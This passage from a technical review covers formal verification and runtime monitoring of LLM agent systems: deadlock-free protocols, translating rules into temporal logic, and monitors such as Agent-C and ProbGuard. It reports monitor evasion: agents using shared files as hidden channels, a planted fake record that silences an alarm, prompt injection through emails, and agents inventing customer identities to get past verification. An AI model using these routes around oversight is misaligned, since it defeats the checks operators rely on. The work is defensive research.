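Protocols proved free of deadlock still got stuck in 14.1% of runs. Livelock, which TLC did not check for, may account for some of these. Agents also sometimes carried out the steps of the program in their prompt in a different order, which the proof does not cover. The monitor cannot prevent this, because it checks only whether an agent may ever send a given message or take a given lock, not whether it may do so at that point. An agent that takes two permitted locks in the wrong order can bring back a deadlock that the repair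 had removed. Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor track each agent's place in its program.

Stricter enforcement may make agents less able to recover from failures, though. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, whereas the monitored agents could improvise. Agents might also lose some of that flexibility under a monitor that enforced the order of steps, unless the protocol included a branch for each likely failure.

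### Deriving every agent's program from one plan

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) present ZipperGen, a system that avoids deadlocks by construction instead of searching for them. A developer writes a single workflow for the whole group, and the software extracts each agent's part as a separate local program, a step called projection. The line "the planner sends the plan to the reviewer" becomes a "send" in the planner's program and a matching "receive" in the reviewer's, so no agent can be left waiting for a message that no program sends.

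Decisions are harder to project, because an agent has to know what other agents have decided. In one of the paper's examples, a planner decides whether its plan needs human review. If the plan needs review, the reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends its result to the orchestrator. The workflow requires the orchestrator to process the critique before the result, but the executor may finish before the reviewer does. If the orchestrator processed whatever arrived first, it would violate the workflow, and no later step could correct the error.

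ZipperGen solves this by giving each decision an owner, here the planner, and adding messages that send the owner's choice of branch to the other agents involved. When the planner's message indicates that a critique is coming, the orchestrator leaves the executor's result in the queue until the critique arrives. In a loop, the owner sends a message in each round indicating whether to continue. For the company's payments, the approver would own the decision, and the payer's program would contain the payment only in the branch that follows an approval.

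Bollig and colleagues proved that any partial run of the projected programs can be extended to a complete one, and checked the proof in Lean. The main difficulty was that agents work at different speeds, so one may have started the second part of a workflow while another is still on the first. Their "zipper lemma" shows that the agents can always complete the first part in a way that fits whatever they have already done in the second.

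The theorem requires the workflow to be well typed, which mainly means that the sender and receiver of each message agree on its data type. It also assumes that messages on each channel arrive in the order they were sent. It guarantees only that the group can finish. The group will actually finish only if every loop ends and every call to a language model, tool or person returns. If the human reviewer doesn't reply, the orchestrator will wait for the critique until someone intervenes. The theorem also doesn't show that the workflow is well designed. If the developer forgot to handle withdrawn approvals, the system would be free of deadlocks but would still pay invoices whose approval had been withdrawn.

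ZipperGen also lets a language model write a workflow during the run, when nobody knows in advance what steps the task will need. The software checks the new workflow's syntax and types and then projects it, so the guarantee against deadlock still applies. But the user loses any assurance, before the workflow starts, that it will do what they wanted.

Bollig and colleagues tested this by asking language models to divide a calculation among three calculator agents. The expression was (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), with x equal to 2 or 3, and they told the models that the whole answer should be 0 if the calculation involved a division by zero. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed the checks on the first attempt, but only six gave the right answer. The other four set only the fraction to 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per workflow but got nine of ten right, while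 GPT-4o mini and two small open models never produced an acceptable workflow. These models are old and the samples are tiny, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But a stronger planner would not remove the limitation that the checks do not test whether a workflow does what was asked.

### Agents that share data

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, considers agents that coordinate through shared data. Database engineers have long studied what can go wrong when several programs read and write the same records. Language models make these problems worse because an agent may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading a record and acting on it. Khan defines four anomalies and uses TLC to produce an example of each:

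- **Stale generation:** an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed in the meantime.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent decides to use a tool that is no longer available when it makes the call.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent's work remains in place although it relied on work that has since been retracted.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

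Suppose an agent is booking a flight. At time 0 it reads the travel date, 14 June, and starts to write the booking request. At time 1 the traveller changes the date to 21 June through a second agent. At time 2 the first agent books a flight for 14 June. Khan's definition of stale generation requires that the second agent's write fall between the first agent's read and final action, and that the new value differ from the one the first agent read. Both conditions hold here, since 0 < 1 < 2 and the dates differ. The late withdrawal in the payment system has the same structure.

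There are two standard ways to prevent this. With pessimistic locking, the booking agent locks the date until the booking is complete, as the payment tool does with the approval record. With snapshot isolation, the agent works without a lock, and the software checks at the end whether the data the agent read has changed. If it has, the software discards the work and the agent has to try again.

Khan measured the overhead of this protection in small teams of agents. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process) on one of three workloads, with no clear increase on the others. Each discarded attempt requires roughly one extra generation, so the overhead grows with the number of conflicts. On a workload in which three agents handled a support ticket in turn, pessimistic locking raised the cost per session to about 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o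 and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking added little on the other two workloads.

Snapshot isolation had less overhead than locking but allowed some stale generation. On the support-ticket workload, stale generation occurred in 33% of unprotected sessions, 3% of sessions with snapshot isolation and none with locking. This version of snapshot isolation checked only agents that wrote to the shared data, so it missed cases where an agent read the ticket and passed on its judgement without writing. Khan also describes a stricter version without this gap, and proves with the program verifier Verus that it prevents stale generation.

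How much stale generation matters depends on how the agents are connected. Khan found none in 600 recorded runs from Cemri and colleagues' collection, where agents rarely read and change the same data. In a test scenario in which a planner, an executor and a monitoring agent shared a workspace, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. Some of these events are harmless. When Khan gave agents the up-to-date value instead of the stale one, a reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, while an editor writing a definition from its own knowledge did so in none of 100.

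Tool calls that take effect in the wrong order can be hard to spot. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a standard component that runs all the tool calls from one turn at the same time. Khan gave GPT-4o mini five tools for setting up a database, the last of which opened it to live traffic. In 22 of 30 turns, the calls took effect in the wrong order, and in some cases traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order, so a person or monitor reading it would not have detected the error. The tools and their delays were simulated, but the component and the model's calls were real. Running the calls one at a time prevented the reordering.

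### Checking workflow graphs

Many developers already describe their agents' work as a graph, in which the nodes are steps and the arrows show what may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four common frameworks, so developers don't have to write a formal model by hand. The tool looks for structural faults, such as steps that lead nowhere. In one example, a developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them. The tool can also check a rule about the order of events by combining the graph with a monitor for that rule and searching for a path that breaks it. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes take about a tenth of a second.

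There is little evidence that the tool helps in practice. Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes and some with deliberate faults. The tool treats every branch as possible, and they did not measure how many false alarms this causes. In LangGraph workflows, it identifies human review steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a real review step called "manager sign-off". Its basic check for human oversight only tests whether the graph contains such a step, though a stricter optional check requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.

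Formal checks can easily go wrong. For example, one of the paper's sample rules, "deploy approval", requires an approval to follow each deployment, so a team that released its software before asking for permission would pass.

### What lies outside the proofs

These proofs mostly do not cover the content of messages. TraceFix's model contains the label "approved", and ZipperGen checks that an approval has the right data type, so engineers still need to test the approver's judgement.

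Whether agents can depart from a protocol depends partly on whether engineers put it in the prompt or in code. TraceFix puts the order of steps in the prompt, which an agent can disregard. In ZipperGen, ordinary code runs each local program and calls the language model only for particular steps, so the model cannot skip a review or send a message early. But a single step might be as broad as "carry out the plan", and an agent with access to a computer could do a great deal within it. Bollig and colleagues suggest deriving runtime monitors from the workflow to check what happens at the boundaries of such steps.

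The proofs also cover only the channels that are in the model. Two TraceFix agents with no permitted channel between them can still communicate through files if both can write to the same disk. The monitor would not react, because it checks only the official message and lock operations and does not restrict the agents' other tools. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found such a route in July 2026. For a proof of isolation to apply to the real system, engineers must either close these routes, for instance with separate disks and restricted network access, or add each one to the model and assume that the agents may send anything through it.

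## Experiments on turning requirements into formal specifications

A proof or a monitor checks only the rule as written. If the formula doesn't mean what the company intended, a model checker may prove the wrong thing and a monitor may let bad payments through, and neither will report a problem.

The rule "no payment before approval" shows how easily this can happen. Here are two ways to write it:

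- (¬pay) W approve
- for every invoice i: (¬pay(i)) W approve(i)

In the first formula, "pay" and "approve" stand for any payment and any approval. Suppose the approver approves invoice 17, for €40, and the payer then pays invoice 18, for €90,000, which nobody has approved. This trace satisfies the first formula because an approval came before the payment. One approval on the first day would permit every later payment. The first formula is the earlier one for a single invoice, so it works only if each invoice has its own monitor. The second formula rejects the trace, but it still allows the payer to pay invoice 17 twice or to pay more than the approved amount. A syntax check accepts both formulas because both are well formed.

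A formula can also be too strict. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a model asked to specify a program that finds the first of the longest strings in a list. The model's formula required that no copy of the chosen string come after any other string of the same length. If the list contains the same longest string twice, no program can satisfy the formula.

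### The first translation experiments

Researchers have measured how often the formulas that language models write have the right meaning. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for English sentences that would be hard to translate into linear temporal logic, along with the intended formulas. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 of the 36 sentences correctly on the first attempt (44.4%), and the open model Bloom translated five.

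At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, including "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold at the same step as a or one step later, G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The tool's formula required b exactly two steps later, G(a → X X b).

The tool shows which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula, so a user can correct one part and ask for a new translation. With at most three rounds of corrections, the number of correct formulas rose to 31 (86.11%). But Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and had the experts' formulas to compare against, so the higher score shows how well the method works for people who can recognise the right formula.

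In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models translate problem descriptions into PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem by its starting situation and its goal. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Because the same problem can be written in many ways, they built an algorithm that checks whether two PDDL descriptions are equivalent. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. So in about seven cases out of ten, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The best model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with extra training on the task, got 34.2% right.

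Dantas and colleagues cite these two percentages in their review as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. The percentages are weak evidence about today's agents because the models are old, the tasks are puzzles rather than rules of conduct, and many errors came from adding object types that the task's version of the language did not use.

The benchmark also contained mistakes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on 100 floor-tile problems. In 58 of them, a faulty template had produced sentences that described a mirror image of the intended grid. Both models built the grid described and scored zero on those problems. On the other 42, Haiku got 22 right and Sonnet got 40. Floor-tile problems make up 39% of the test set, so if this sample is typical, about a fifth of the test set had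 faulty text. Software generated the problems and scored the answers, so neither step required anyone to read the sentences.

### Results with models from 2026

Newer models do much better on ordinary requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was correct 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The weakest model, GPT 5-mini, was correct 63% of the time.

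The models had the most trouble with permissions and exceptions. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either one did.

The same mistake is easy to make with payments. Suppose the payer may pay except while the account is frozen. The company needs G(frozen → ¬pay). The formula G(¬frozen → may_pay) would still allow the payer to pay from a frozen account, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

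Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. Only 27% of the translations were correct. The incorrect formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. These results matter for groups of agents because their rules are largely about who may do what.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 1,475 formulas, mostly at random, described each in English in four ways, and used software to check whether a model's translation of the English back into a formula was equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right without examples in its prompt and 69.0% with them. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% and 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some were far more convoluted than anything a company would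 write, so these averages probably understate the models' accuracy on typical rules.

But the abstract symbols also made the task easier in one respect. When Bayat and colleagues replaced them with coloured regions for a robot to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right. Anyone translating real requirements has to decide which events the words refer to, as well as how to combine them. If the company's log records a withdrawn approval as "revoke" but the formula refers to "withdraw", the monitor will never detect a withdrawn approval.

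A model writing a specification may also copy mistakes from the program that the specification is meant to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models an English requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, each model's specification matched the requirement only about a quarter of the time (26.0% for GPT-5.5). That figure may be too low, because the automatic check could not classify a third of GPT-5.5's specifications and the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

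The most worrying cases were the 33 faulty programs that passed verification against GPT-5.5's specifications. In 27 of them, the specification described the program's wrong behaviour as if it were required. Wang and colleagues then had the models first reason about the requirement without seeing the code, but this raised the three models' total of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. A model might make the same kind of mistake if it reads a flawed coordination protocol while writing the specification for it.

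### A list of thirty properties

A company can avoid some translation by starting from a standard list. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, provide one for systems with an orchestrator, which they call the host agent. It has 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a sub-task, which moves through states such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed". Most of the formulas use a logic that considers all the ways a run could continue. AG means "always, in every possible run", and AF means "eventually, in every possible run". Three examples:

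- AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H): every user request eventually gets a response from the host agent.
- AG(CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE)): the host agent calls an outside agent or tool only if that agent or tool has passed validation.
- AG(state = COMPLETED → previous_state = IN PROGRESS): a sub-task can become "completed" only directly from "in progress".

The list can remind engineers of requirements they have forgotten, but some of the formulas are weaker than their labels suggest. The validation property assumes that the validation module works correctly, which is the difficult part. The two properties labelled "fairness" require only that every call to another agent or a tool eventually gets a response, even if that response is always a refusal.

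Some of the properties also conflict if read literally. Suppose one agent gathers market data, a second uses it to calculate risk, and a third invests. The data gathering fails permanently, and the host agent has no alternative plan. Under one property, a sub-task cannot start until the sub-tasks it depends on are complete, so the risk calculation can never start. Under another, the host agent can respond to the user only after it has started every sub-task. The user therefore never receives a response, not even an error message, which violates the first property quoted above. An exception for sub-tasks that can no longer start would solve this. A model checker could find the conflict if the model included permanent failures.

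### Requirements that are hard to write down

Many important requirements are easy to formalise once engineers have settled the details:

| Kind | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No payment of an invoice before its own approval | (¬pay(i)) W approve(i) |
| Permission | Only the paying agent makes payments | G(pay(i) → by_payer) |
| Termination | Every request ends in a payment or a refusal | G(request(i) → F(pay(i) ∨ refuse(i))) |
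| Budget | Total payments never exceed €50,000 | G(total ≤ 50,000) |

All four rules refer to events or amounts that ordinary software can record, and people can agree on what would count as a violation. Language models can help draft such rules for whole groups of agents. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) presents a method that turns short descriptions into rules that a monitor can run directly, such as rules about the periods in which an agent may perform an action.

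Requirements about how the whole group behaves are much harder to formalize. Suppose an orchestrator distributes work among ten agents and one of them never gets any. The formula "every agent gets work infinitely often" would forbid this, but it would also force the orchestrator to keep using an agent that does bad work. Deciding whether the exclusion is unfair requires a definition of good work, on which people may reasonably disagree. It also requires comparing how the orchestrator treats equally good agents over many runs, because a single trace isn't enough evidence.

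Gradual drift from a goal is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a rule lets agents revise a cost estimate by at most 5% at a time. After 20 upward revisions, the estimate could be 2.65 times the original, even though every revision obeyed the rule. Engineers can detect drift in a number by comparing each new value with the original. But there is no agreed measure of how far agents have drifted from a goal such as "make our customer support more helpful", and some changes are improvements the company would welcome.

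A ban on collusion has to refer to what the operators intended and would approve, which the log doesn't record. For example, two agents that divide invoices between them may be working efficiently or avoiding a strict reviewer.

As with hyperproperties, engineers can write simpler substitutes, such as a ban on messages between reviewers, a minimum share of the work for each agent, or regular checks of the current plan against the original instructions. These substitutes detect only some of the misconduct and restrict some harmless behaviour.

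### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to ask the user what the rule means. In the system by Bayat and colleagues, software translates the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user confirms the translation before the system continues. They have not yet measured how this step affects the results. It might not help with the faulty payment rule, because the translation would be something like "no payment happens until an approval happens", which sounds fine. Concrete traces may work better. A user asked whether "approve invoice 17, pay invoice 18" is allowed would probably notice the problem at once.

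Specification mining automatically derives rules from recorded runs. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) presents a method that can learn rules about how data change as well as rules about which events occur. Mining saves people from thinking of every rule, but it finds what usually happens, which may differ from what should happen. If every payment in the company's records followed its own approval, both versions of the payment rule fit the records, and only a trace with a mismatched approval, labelled as bad, can tell them apart. If the records contain mismatched payments that nobody noticed, the miner may reject the correct rule.

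Rules can also come from existing documents. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's prompt and tool descriptions. The tool instructs the model to extract only rules the text states directly, which guards against invented rules but leaves out anything the text's author took for granted.

Expert review can catch errors of meaning, but experts are scarce. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.5 took 34 minutes to turn 607 written policies for agents into rules that compiled. Two other AI agents cross-checked all the rules, and people reviewed a random 100. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes, up to about 16 of the 607 rules could still have been wrong, at the 95% confidence level. Software can make the review easier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking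 that every written requirement has at least one corresponding rule, and searching the rules for contradictions and for cases where they unexpectedly allow an action. These checks can't find requirements that were never written down.

Libraries of reusable rules let many companies share the work of careful review. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a library of rules that engineers can apply to different agents doing the same kind of work, and software that checks the rules for conflicts. One of the library's building blocks tests whether a field in a tool call equals a stored value. Engineers can store the number of an approved invoice and require the payment to carry the same number, so that approval of one invoice can't be used to pay another.

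But someone still has to connect the library to the company's software by specifying which tool call counts as an approval and which field identifies the invoice. If an engineer mistakenly chooses the supplier's number for that field, approval of one invoice will allow payment of any other invoice from the same supplier.

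## Experiments on monitors that watch and block agents' actions

Once a company has a correct formula for its payment rule, it needs a program that applies the formula to what its agents do. Researchers have built several. Some block a forbidden action just before it happens, and others try to predict a violation early enough to avoid it. Nearly all the measured results come from experiments with single agents.

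### A gate for the payment rule

Suppose the company builds its monitor into the payment tool. When the payer tries to pay an invoice, the tool holds the request, looks up the invoice's current state in the monitor, and pays only if that state is "approved". A run for invoice 17 might go like this:

| Event | State afterwards | What the tool does | Verdict if attempts count | Verdict if only completed payments count |
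|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer tries to pay | Not approved | Blocks | False | Inconclusive |
| Approver approves | Approved | Nothing | False | Inconclusive |
| Approver withdraws | Not approved | Nothing | False | Inconclusive |
| Payer tries to pay | Not approved | Blocks | False | Inconclusive |
| Approver approves again | Approved | Nothing | False | Inconclusive |
| Payer tries to pay | Approved | Pays | False | Inconclusive |

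The two verdicts differ because a blocked payment is attempted but never takes effect. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, considers this distinction between attempts and effects essential for blocking. If the rule forbids even trying to pay without approval, the first event permanently violates it. A tool that refused everything after a violation would then also refuse the last payment, which is valid. If the rule covers only completed payments, nobody has broken it yet. The company can use the second version to decide what to block and the first to record attempts, since someone should investigate a payer that keeps trying to pay without approval. Resetting the monitor after each block would be a mistake, because it could erase an approval or a withdrawal that still matters.

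Ferrando proves that this kind of gate prevents every violation under four conditions. Every payment has to pass through the gate, so the payer must not have a password for the bank's website. The gate has to handle one payment at a time. Otherwise, if the agents have spent €40,000 of a €50,000 budget, two simultaneous requests for €8,000 could each pass the budget check and together exceed the limit. The monitor has to reject every request that would break the rule. And if the monitor crashes or responds too late, the tool has to refuse the payment.

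### Blocking by rule: AgentSpec and Agent-C

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, if an agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the agent is paused and the user is asked for confirmation (the response). A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The company's rule could have the trigger "pay", the condition "no valid approval on record" and the response "stop".

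One study tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agents. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online, and tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, 58 of which were harmless. Most of the 89 programs the rules did not flag lacked the flaw the instructions had called for. In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

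Evaluating a condition took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Asking a person or a language model takes much longer. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the high scores show that the rules work against known dangers but provide little evidence about dangers that nobody has thought of.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which has built-in operators for the order of events and checks each tool call before the agent can carry it out. In a slightly simplified form of its language, the payment rule could read:

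Before(pay(invoice = i), check_approval(invoice = j), i = j and output = "approved")

Under this rule, the payer must look up an invoice's approval and receive the answer "approved" before paying that invoice. The rule alone would still allow a payment if the approver withdrew the approval after the lookup. Agent-C can also read the current state of a database just before a call, so a developer could require that the approval still stands.

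When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a logic solver to check whether the extended trace can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open model, Agent-C can restart generation from the point where the call began. Commercial providers don't give the access this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again, which uses more tokens. After a set number of failed attempts, the model receives an error message.

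Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each comes with a written policy, such as confirming customers' identity before looking at their orders. The baselines were AgentSpec, an agent without any guardrail, and DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each action against the policy in plain English. These are some of the results:

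| Model | Guardrail | Shop: obeyed policy | Shop: safe success | Airline: obeyed policy | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
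| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |

Agent-C's design almost guarantees perfect compliance, since it never lets through a call that breaks the rules as its developers wrote them, though errors in translating the policy could still matter. Safe success is the more informative measure, and it rose in nearly every case. The exception in the table is the airline case with Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec did slightly better. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, so an expert in AgentSpec might have got better results from it.

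They also wrote 17 tasks for the shop in which a malicious customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C.

### Predicting a violation: ProbGuard

Blocking an action at the last moment doesn't always prevent a violation. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the monitor steps in just before the limit, the robot may be too far away to get back in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation in advance.

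ProbGuard first records runs and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The software counts how often one state followed another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. It can then calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

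A very simple chain for the payment system could have three states for an invoice: waiting, settled (properly paid or refused), and wrongly paid. Suppose the recorded runs contain 97 steps that began with a waiting invoice. After 69 of them the invoice was still waiting, after 26 it was settled, and after 2 it was wrongly paid. ProbGuard adds one to each count, making them 70, 27 and 3 out of 100, so that a possible event doesn't get a probability of zero just because it never happened in a small sample.

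Let p be the chance that a waiting invoice ends up wrongly paid. This can happen at the next step, with a probability of 3%. Or the invoice can still be waiting after the next step, with a probability of 70%, and then it faces the same chance p again:

p = 0.03 + 0.70 × p, so p = 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10

The risk at the next step is 3%, but the total risk is 10%. If the company sets a 5% limit, the monitor intervenes while the invoice is still waiting. A useful chain would have more states, such as "waiting, and the supplier has complained twice", so that the estimated risk could rise and fall during a run.

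ProbGuard can intervene by stopping the agent, or by adding a warning to its prompt so that it can change its plan. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried both with a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Highest risk allowed | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
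| Stop | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and replan | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent with warnings completed 47.74% of all tasks, which is 80.4% of its completion rate without a monitor. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec. The comparison between the two also covers the effort of writing rules, but not safety.

They also tested the method on a self-driving system in a simulator. With a limit that caused no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and 0.01 seconds is too short to do anything. With the strictest limit, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe test scenario, so that setting would be useless in practice.

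Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They would have needed at least 530 runs for the household agent, and sometimes about 100,000, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated risk is within ten percentage points of the true risk. Even this guarantee assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant about the past. If a payer becomes more reckless after each refusal and the model has no fact for refusals, the estimate will be wrong.

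Calculating the risk from scratch took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Calculating it in advance for every state cut the overhead to less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. A chain for a whole group of agents would need far more states.

### The verifier tax

At the same 10% limit, the household agent completed more than four times as many tasks when it received warnings as when the monitor stopped it. An agent's response to an intervention can therefore matter as much as whether the monitor detects the danger. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after a verifier rejects their actions in *The Verifier Tax*.

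They also used τ-bench, testing two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the simplest design, the agent acted without any check. In the other two, the same model also played a planner and a verifier. The verifier could reject an action and give a reason, and the agent then had up to three attempts to find a better action. In one of these two designs, the verifier's prompt also contained explicit policy rules.

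The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in every setting except one, where it was 5.3%. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

The verifier added a lot of overhead and improved safety very little, but it did not cause the low rate of safe success, which was between 0% and 2.6% without it. Agents without it completed up to 29% of their tasks, safely or not, and those using GPT-OSS-20B nearly always broke the policy. Rejections did not reduce overall success much either. Runs with a rejection but no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

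Blocking an action stops the agent from pursuing its goal in one way but doesn't give it a permitted alternative. The agent may repeat the same action, give up, or try another forbidden action that the verifier doesn't detect. In these tests, the forbidden action was usually making up information. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task without confirming who the customer was.

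The verifier was unlikely to stop this because its instructions told it to approve every search for a customer. Made-up identifiers or similar fabrications appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs in the shop, so the 94% interception rate, measured with the same model in the same shop, is very unlikely to include them. That rate is better evidence about the actions this verifier checked for than about unsafe actions in general.

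Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier tax as "Very Low" because it rests on one study that nobody has independently replicated. Larger models may also recover better. Agent-C's results on τ-bench suggest that the problem is avoidable. With Qwen3-8B, which is even smaller than the two models Sah and colleagues used, Agent-C raised safe success in the shop from 11% to 42%. The two studies differ in their prompts, rules and scoring, so this is not a direct refutation. But Agent-C checks that the order belongs to the customer whose identity the agent confirmed, and an invented customer would fail that check.

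Sah and colleagues propose that verifiers help agents replan safely by including a permitted next step with a rejection, such as "The approver withdrew this approval because the bank details are false. Ask the supplier for the correct details and submit the invoice again." They also propose a gate that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. They have tested neither idea. ProbGuard's warnings are some evidence for the first, although they name only the danger and the agent has to work out a safe alternative.

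### Monitoring recorded attacks

A monitor can use only the information in the trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the standard collections of attacks on agents leave out much of what a monitor would need. They fed recorded runs from two of these collections, AgentDojo and STAC, into an existing monitor, MonPoly, without running any agents. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one.

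They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending information out, and changing devices or settings. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. The rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, far too many for automatic blocking. In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually only one call earlier.

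On the AgentDojo banking tasks, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. They flagged so many harmless runs because the recordings contain hardly any approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn, so they cannot approve anything. The rule "No payment before approval" therefore flags every payment.

A rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared before in the account's records uses more of the trace and did better than flagging every transfer. It reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, though detection of attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 harmless banking runs for GPT-4o, but runs of other models showed the same pattern.

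But an attacker can write to the trace too. Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line that looked like an account record and named the attacker as a known recipient. This silenced the alarm in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if a lookup made by the agent returned the name. The trick stopped working completely, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who can tamper with the account database would still evade the rule.

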